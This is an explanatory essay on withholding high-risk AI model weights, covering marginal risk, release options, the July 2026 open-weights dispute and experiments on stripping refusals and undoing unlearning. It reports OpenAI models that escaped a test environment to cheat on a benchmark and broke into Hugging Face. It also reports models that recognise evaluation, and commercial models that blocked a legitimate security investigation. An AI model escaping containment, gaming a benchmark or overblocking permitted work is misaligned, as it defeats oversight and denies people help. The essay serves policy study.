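# Withholding the Weights of High-Risk AI Models, and Oversight by Several Institutions as a Substitute

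## What it means to publish a model's weights, and what the alternatives are

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Others keep the weights and offer the model only through a service they control. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of every model or withhold those of the few models that could help someone mount a severe cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also disagree about what could replace publication, because much research, business and outside checking now depends on downloadable weights.

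### What a holder of the weights can do

A model's architecture lays out a long series of calculations, and the weights are the values used in them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Good weights are expensive to produce. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

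Copying the weights costs almost nothing. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder because it requires expensive chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that it needs at least eight Nvidia H100s at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. People can also rent such chips, and small models run on a personal computer.

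Anyone with the files and the hardware can use the model in private. They can fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, which can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says they can also compress the model to make it cheaper to run, combine it with other models, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass on the altered version. None of this requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer may never learn of it.

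A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, limit how many requests each customer makes, close an account, fix a safeguard for all users at once, or switch the model off. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Two are that the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. Most of the benefits come from the other three: broader access, easier customisation and local use.

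A developer cannot recall published weights because copies remain on private disks, and their owners can share them again. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can still take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Some control remains where a commercial host runs the model for its customers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the host knows which models it is serving and could work with the developer to monitor them.

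A developer that withholds its weights has these powers only while the weights are secure. Someone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards, just as someone who downloaded an open-weight model could. No such theft had been publicly documented and confirmed by December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

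### Open-weight and open-source models

Companies often call downloadable models "open source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reserves the term for systems that come with all the necessary code, data and parameters, under legal terms the Initiative approves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none came with the required account of its training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, as fully open. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models between these and less open releases, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

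Without the training data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or find out what went into it, so an open-weight release allows less scrutiny than the word "open" suggests. The dispute is about weights because they are enough to run and retrain a model, so someone who wants to misuse it hardly needs the data or code.

Licences can set conditions on the use of published weights, but it is uncertain how enforceable those conditions are. DeepSeek publishes under the permissive MIT licence, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model and earn more than $20 million. According to Lambert, many such terms have never come before a court. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

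Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of them Chinese. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed-weight model on general ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer gap in cyberattack and defence. By Mozilla's count, open-weight models were also eight of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

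### The range of release options

There are several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted five years of releases into six levels. The table lists them in order and adds what each means for control of the weights. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Whom the developer can refuse | Example |
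|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer | Everyone outside the company, and staff without clearance | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | The developer at first; others later, if the last stage is a download | Anyone the current stage leaves out | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access, through a website or app | The developer | Any user, at any time | Midjourney |
| API access | The developer | Any user, at any time | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
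| Downloadable | Everyone who has a copy | Applicants before the download, if the developer screens them; nobody afterwards | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Everyone, with the data and code as well | Nobody | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The sharpest change comes between API access and download. A developer that has not published the weights can still expand or restrict access, but once it has published them, it can only publish more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. Its view is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer that mistakenly waits loses time and whatever good the model would have done meanwhile, but it can correct that mistake, whereas it cannot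 undo a mistaken decision to publish.

Screening people before they download a model's weights does not reliably keep the weights from spreading. In March 2023 Meta tried to restrict who could have its first LLaMA model, but the weights became public anyway. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began a staged release with hosted access. Solaiman still considers screening a useful but unreliable barrier.

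Some developers that offer API access let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken safeguards this way too, although the developer can then cut them off. With structured access, a developer lets chosen people, such as safety researchers or auditors, use or study a model under controls without giving them the weights. In all these arrangements, one party decides who gets access. Solaiman warned that this concentrates power in the company that decides, and proposals to share the decisions among several institutions try to address that objection.

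### Dangerous capabilities, marginal risk and safeguards

Most proposals to withhold weights cover only models with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Its examples include helping non-experts obtain known biological weapons and giving attackers unprecedented means of breaking into computer systems. A model that writes spam or biased text can do real damage but still fall well below this threshold.

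How much risk a release adds depends on what existing models, tools and information already make possible, as well as on the model's own capabilities. This added risk is called marginal risk. Suppose a new model can explain a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Publishing its weights adds little risk if a textbook explains the step equally well, but a good deal more if the only other source is a closed-weight model whose developer blocks such questions. Each release also becomes part of what already exists when someone assesses the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

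Developers use safeguards to try to keep dangerous capabilities from doing harm. For publication, it matters whether a safeguard is in the weights or in the service around the model. Developers build safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests. Some also practise data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Safeguards in the service include filters that check questions and answers, account monitoring, identity checks and bans.

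Safeguards built into the developer's service don't come with published weights. Anyone who has the weights can alter the safeguards within them, so the value of those safeguards depends on tamper resistance, which is how well they survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that numerous open-weight models have versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards or to perform harmful tasks. Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and share a version that many others download, though each of them still has to find the hardware to run the largest models.

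### Two separate questions

Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. They also argued that developers can pursue the aims of publication by less risky means, such as staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and wider participation in decisions about AI. The two claims are easy to conflate, but a person can accept the one about risk and doubt the one about substitutes. In that case, withholding may still be right, but it would sacrifice benefits of publication that nobody has found another way to provide. A person can also think the risks are exaggerated and still want independent testing of every strong model.

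Both questions were in open dispute in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and about twenty other companies and organisations, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published, but opposes prohibiting open weights. Three days later Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, released *Our position on open-weights models*. It describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two documents disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but neither asks for a ban on open-weight models.

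A substitute for publication therefore only has to cover the models that developers withhold, while the rest stay available to download. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. No proposal to withhold dangerous models would affect that use. For the withheld models, someone would have to supply at least five things that publication now provides.

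Anyone with the weights can test a model, compare its behaviour with the developer's claims and publish the results without asking permission. They can also attack it with the tools a criminal would use. Publishing the weights makes this scrutiny possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. A substitute for publication would need independent evaluators with deep access to the model and the freedom to report what they find, even when it embarrasses the developer.

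**Research access.** Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, often requires the weights. Other studies need a version without safety filters, or need the same version to remain available so that a second team can repeat the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues observe that closed-weight developers regularly retire old models. An ordinary API account meets none of these needs. A structured-access scheme could meet them if it also admits researchers who have little money and no ties to the company.

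**Use by defenders.** Security teams run open-weight models on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to break-ins, often with data they are not allowed to send to another company. If attackers obtain comparable models elsewhere, defenders without access fall behind. A developer can give selected defenders early access to a withheld model, but it can easily leave out the small organisations that most need help.

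**Competition.** Startups can build on a published model instead of training their own, and its availability holds down what others charge. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the best closed one on a general index of ability, at 60 per cent of the price. Testing and auditing a withheld model don't replace this competition, because the owner still decides who may buy access and on what terms, unless the institutions inspecting the model also have a say in those decisions.

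Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on a few firms. A customer with its own copy can keep using it even if the supplier raises prices, changes the model or closes the account. More importantly, anyone who holds the weights can decide what the model may do, including for a language or community the developer never considered, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model makes that decision alone. Shared oversight could spread this authority among several bodies without spreading the weights, but only if those bodies can overrule the developer. A panel that the developer appoints and may ignore would not meet that condition.

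## The arguments for and against withholding

Few people want developers to publish the weights of every model, and even fewer want them to publish none. People disagree about models that might be dangerous, including how much harm publication would add, how much good it would do, and which side has to prove its case when there is little evidence.

### Release cannot be undone

When a model is released, nobody knows everything it can do, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. A developer with a possibly dangerous model should therefore wait until it knows more, since it can always publish later.

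Of these premises, only the one about unknown abilities needs much defence. Users keep finding new uses for a model after release by fine-tuning it and connecting it to other software. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical for anyone who gets past its refusals. They also warn that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

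The argument supports only a delay, though, and only if the developer uses the time to learn more about the model, such as by testing it. There must also be a specific reason to suspect danger. Nobody can rule out undiscovered abilities in any model, so uncertainty alone would justify keeping every model closed for ever.

Waiting can do lasting damage too. Ben Brooks fears in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that holding back the strongest models will leave everyone dependent on a few firms, and a later release might not undo this. The risk is much smaller if the delay is short and tied to named tests than if it is open-ended.

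### Attackers may gain more than defenders

Publishing the weights gives attackers and defenders the same model. If attackers can use it faster than defenders can protect everyone, and a single successful attack can kill many people, then publication does more harm than good, even if almost all users mean well.

Whether attackers have that advantage depends on the field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors to consider when deciding whether to publish AI research, including trained models. Publication helps attackers less if they would have gained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. It helps them most if they can use a result but could not have produced it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to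 adopt it.

Announcing a software flaw usually helps defence once the maker has had time to fix it, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. For some viruses, such as HIV, there is still no vaccine to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers had taken their belief in openness from computer security without checking that the same conditions held.

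The main worry is biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly, using widely available materials. He added that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a fear to be tested, not as an established fact.

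Experiments have given mixed results on how much models help beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people who had little experience. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

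People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The effect was much larger on tasks that need only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts without it on three of four tests. Together, the two studies suggest that hands-on skill was the main obstacle for beginners in 2025. That is limited comfort now, because models have improved a great deal since then and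 neither study shows what a trained biologist could do with AI.

Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason for calm. It argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI would presumably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and frighten governments into acting. The essay concedes that this warning might never come, because attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. Even if it does, a government that acts after the first attack can stop new releases but can't retrieve the copies people already have.

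### Nobody can monitor private use

Nobody can monitor a copy of a model on a private computer, so some misuse goes ahead that a host would have stopped. This already happens with images of child sexual abuse. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models. These models run offline, where there is little chance of detecting or blocking the material.

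How much this loss matters depends on whether a host can recognise misuse. In cybersecurity it often can't, because attackers and defenders search code for the same flaws. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe. Brooks accepts that restrictions and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce several kinds of risk, but he wants others to share the work, including the biology companies that sell the materials needed to make a weapon.

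Those outside checks matter more for open-weight models. The forum essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that training a model to refuse offers little protection once attackers hold the weights. A supplier's checks on its customers still work, because an attacker has to buy the materials whichever model gave the advice.

### How much risk a release adds

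The main argument for release is that its marginal risk is often low, in which case withholding the weights gives up real benefits for hardly any added safety. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* recorded broad agreement that marginal risk was the right thing to measure.

Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step method for assessing it and tried the method on two kinds of misuse. The table shows their findings for both at each step, as of February 2024.

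| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need to find only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
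| 3. Describe the defences without open-weight models | Layers of security, patches, rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms take images down, but the software has spread too widely to stop |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Fine-tuned models make it easy to target a specific person, and many people have done so |
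| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk | Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems | The models run on a phone, so only specialised versions and the images themselves are practical targets |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance does not shift sharply | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
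| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

A property such as the impossibility of recall can therefore matter a great deal for one kind of misuse and very little for another. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. They found six of the studies incomplete, but stressed that those studies might still be right. Some had described a threat without comparing it with what people could already do, which explains why researchers could read the same evidence and disagree.

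The low rating for software flaws is out of date. It relied on the absence of known attacks and on the assumption in step 6 that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems without human direction. Those models were closed-weight, but open-weight models are only months behind, so the assessment needs repeating for current systems.

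Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their method to settle release decisions by itself. It does not weigh benefits against risks or consider the downsides of withholding. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

People often claim that marginal risk is low without measuring it. Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't compare open-weight models systematically with the alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A claim that marginal risk is high needs the same comparison, so the lack of evidence doesn't favour either side.

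### Small increases add up

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the baseline a developer uses keeps changing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines. One is a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. The other includes the most dangerous models already available, so each release makes the next one look safer.

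Suppose, for example, that each new release raises the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Developers' safety policies use inconsistent baselines, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says total risk could therefore rise without anyone noticing. Some policies also let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that a company can rarely measure a competitor's model accurately, so it may weaken its safeguards by mistake. One careless developer could also lead many others to weaken theirs at once.

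Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that after one developer justified an open-weight release by comparing it with what was already available, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks. Neither company presented comparable evaluations.

Several authors would therefore limit the comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, and would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that otherwise each company may behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

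The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while less careful ones carry on. Under such a baseline, a developer is also blamed for harm that withholding its model would not prevent. Both baselines are useful if people don't confuse them. A government can measure how much danger has built up by comparing a model with the world before modern AI. A developer deciding whether to release one can compare it with today's models to see what its decision would change.

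### A worked example

The following example is invented. Its numbers show how the arguments affect one another and are not estimates of any real model.

In a hypothetical case, publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit a year. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes 400 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 per cent of 400, or 20, so releasing the model now yields 10 − 20 = −10. Withholding it permanently yields 0, which is better.

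The developer could instead spend three months on a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. Nine months of benefit remain, worth 7.5. The model has a 96 per cent chance of passing, 95 per cent because it is safe and 1 per cent because the test misses the danger. The expected benefit is therefore 7.2. The expected harm is 1 per cent of 400, or 4, which leaves 3.2, so testing is the best choice.

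Now suppose existing models already allow 90 per cent of the harm. Publishing a dangerous model then adds only 40 in harm, and releasing now yields 10 − 2 = 8. Testing first yields 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, so the delay is no longer worthwhile.

| Situation | Release now | Test, then release if the model passes | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model adds a cost of 400 | −10 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Existing models already allow 90% of the harm | 8 | 6.8 | 0 |
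| Existing models already allow 90% of the harm and supply 90% of the benefit | −1 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last row discounts the benefits of a release, which the low-risk argument tends not to do. If existing models can do most of the harm, they can probably do much of the good as well, so anyone who discounts the harm of a release because similar models exist should also discount its benefits. Counting only the added benefit divides every figure in the first row by ten, and testing is again the better choice.

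With the full 10 units of benefit, releasing now and testing first are equally good when a dangerous model adds 70 units of harm. If the added harm stays at 400, testing is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.8 per cent. People who agree that a model is probably safe can therefore still disagree about testing it, if some take "probably" to mean 95 per cent and others 99.5 per cent.

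The example treats each release separately. A developer that uses the second row may be right about its own model while a series of such decisions steadily increases the total danger.

### Defenders need capable models too

The best evidence that withholding weights may weaken defence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and sent none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log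 outside the company.

Within two weeks, NVIDIA and more than a hundred partners had formed an alliance to promote open tools for cyber defence. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA cites the Hugging Face case and asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

The case is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines, but weaker evidence for publishing more dangerous models, since GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough for the job. Approving security teams in advance could have prevented the refusals, although Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs to another company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

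The attack also counts against treating closed-weight models as safe. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI kept the weights private throughout, which did not prevent the accident but did let OpenAI control who else could run the same models.

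### Outside research, and what it might cost

Withholding the weights would slow some outside research that could make later, more powerful models safer. This argument against withholding is persuasive if the research requires the particular models that are dangerous to publish and researchers can't get access to them another way.

In the forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt weighed this benefit against the deaths that could result from releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed-weight models had these abilities.

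The figure is an average over many years without a disaster and a few terrible ones. Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and guessed that publication would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching his total requires a rise of about 0.3 points or some deadlier pandemics. He called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

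He still thought the benefits were probably larger. He put the chance that AI systems would escape human control and take over at roughly 30 per cent, and he expected open-weight models to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. But he would not campaign for publication, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also did not think people worried about an AI takeover should campaign against publication.

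He expected publication to become harmful once models were strong enough to speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or to copy themselves and survive without human help. He also thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the early biological risk, though not the risk from models that help with advanced weapons research.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on how much safety research uses the largest open-weight models. One commenter on the essay found little sign that researchers used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They mostly worked with much smaller models, which developers could keep publishing for longer. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion weights and would move to larger ones. He also wrote that publication would have substantially lower benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access. His argument for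 accepting so many deaths is therefore partly an argument for structured access, which might allow the research without those deaths.

### Concentration of power

If AI becomes essential to work and government, the few firms that can afford to train the leading models will have great power over everyone else. Published weights limit that power because the firms cannot take them back.

Brooks calls the alternative "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025, which suggests how much people do with weights they control. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many services depend on one model, they can all fail together, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same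 chip designs.

Published weights only partly solve this problem. Someone who has downloaded a model owns that version but depends on its publisher for new ones, and the publisher may stop releasing them. Meta, long the best-known advocate of open-weight models, delayed its largest one in 2025 and suggested that it might keep future models closed. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that publication does much to reduce concentration among the companies that make chips and supply computing power. Brooks concedes that few firms may be able to pay for the most advanced models and give them away.

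The number of models developers would withhold also matters. A model that is good at programming is usually good at finding security flaws too, so a rule against publishing dangerous models could keep the best general-purpose models permanently in the hands of their developers, which is what Brooks fears. If dangerous abilities were rare and separable from useful ones, only a few models would stay closed and ordinary users would lose little.

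Jake Gold, a software engineer, would remove the exception. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks for a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Companies could still withhold the weights of models they use only internally, and governments could still see unreleased models. He argues that large AI companies will help write any other regulation, since few others understand the technology, and that these rules will protect them from smaller competitors. He also believes his law would slow AI development.

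Large companies often benefit from complicated rules, and any system of oversight has to deal with that. But Gold's remedy has serious problems. He does not discuss what to do if a publicly offered model could help someone make a biological weapon. His law would also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves, because they would have to give away any model they sold to the public. That could leave the most powerful systems with less outside scrutiny than they have now.

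### The dispute of July 2026

Supporters and opponents of withholding argued publicly after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter that NVIDIA and other companies signed in support of open weights appeared on July 24. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed-weight models.

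The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models cheaply, strengthen competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want governments to fund computing power and shared testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

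The comparison with open-source software is useful in arguments about competition but weaker in arguments about safety. When outsiders find a flaw in open-source code, its maintainers can correct it for everyone who installs the update, but if they find that a published model can help make a weapon, no update removes that ability from the copies people already have.

In a reply published by Anthropic on July 27, Amodei rejected a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not hinder criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, in at least some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

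Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. He also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and to stop companies from copying American models by training on those models' answers at industrial scale.

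Each side's position roughly matches its business interests. Axios notes that Nvidia gains whenever a new model increases demand for its chips, while Anthropic earns its money from models that only it controls. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they sell access in the same way as Anthropic, so business interests don't fully explain the positions. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) argues that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Self-interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't make either side's arguments wrong.

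The two sides are closer on testing than their public quarrel suggested. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation, and Brooks, who opposes precautionary limits, would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release. It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails. Mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing dangerous models if developers may not publish a model that fails. If failure has no consequence, they only have to disclose the danger before release. Amodei's statement leaves this open, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

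The tests may also be inconclusive. Brooks would allow publication unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, and the letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For a model that might help cause a pandemic, demonstrated harm would come too late. But requiring developers to prove safety could keep a model closed indefinitely, since no test can prove that a model has no dangerous use.

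Hedlin adds that withholding weights in one country may not reduce the danger. If American developers stopped publishing weights, people elsewhere would keep downloading Chinese models, some of which may be less safe. He would rather have the US government pay developers for open-weight models that meet standards of safety and performance. This would work only if developers can build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

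## Experiments on whether safeguards survive publication

A developer could publish a dangerous model safely if its safeguards kept working after strangers had the weights. Of the several methods researchers have tried, the most successful is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, which makes some dangerous knowledge much harder to restore. This method is less promising for hacking skills. The most thorough public tests have also used models far smaller than those whose release is disputed.

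### Why filters and refusals fail

Users of a published model can switch off any filter around it, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This brief training does not remove the facts the model has already learned from a vast amount of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A little more fine-tuning can undo the refusal training.

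In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability refusal training hides. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing the refusals. They counted how many of about 1,100 dangerous requests each model answered, as a measure of willingness. To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related expert knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

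Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of requests about biological weapons. After their refusals were removed, the models complied with up to 95 per cent. Their scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely changed, so the original models already had the knowledge.

The difference between the two versions grew with the size of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues roughly measured how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying the share of requests it complied with by the share of WMDP biology questions it answered correctly. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, answered about 55 per cent of the questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85 per cent. If both complied with 5 per cent of requests, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04 and look about equally safe. If both complied with 95 per cent, they would score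 0.52 and 0.81. A developer that tests only the version with safeguards could therefore miss the growing danger.

The measure is crude because a model may be worse at answering real questions about weapons than harmless multiple-choice ones. The study also covered only two families of models, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge itself from a finished model. A typical method trains the model on both hazardous and ordinary text. On the hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise, so that the model can no longer process the subject properly. On the ordinary text, it keeps that activity close to what it was before.

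This appears to work until the model is fine-tuned. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested a well-known method called RMU on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. RMU cut the model's WMDP biology score from 70.5 per cent to 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing, and lowered its general-knowledge score by less than 2 points. The researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it in 26 different ways, after which its biology score averaged 64.9 per cent.

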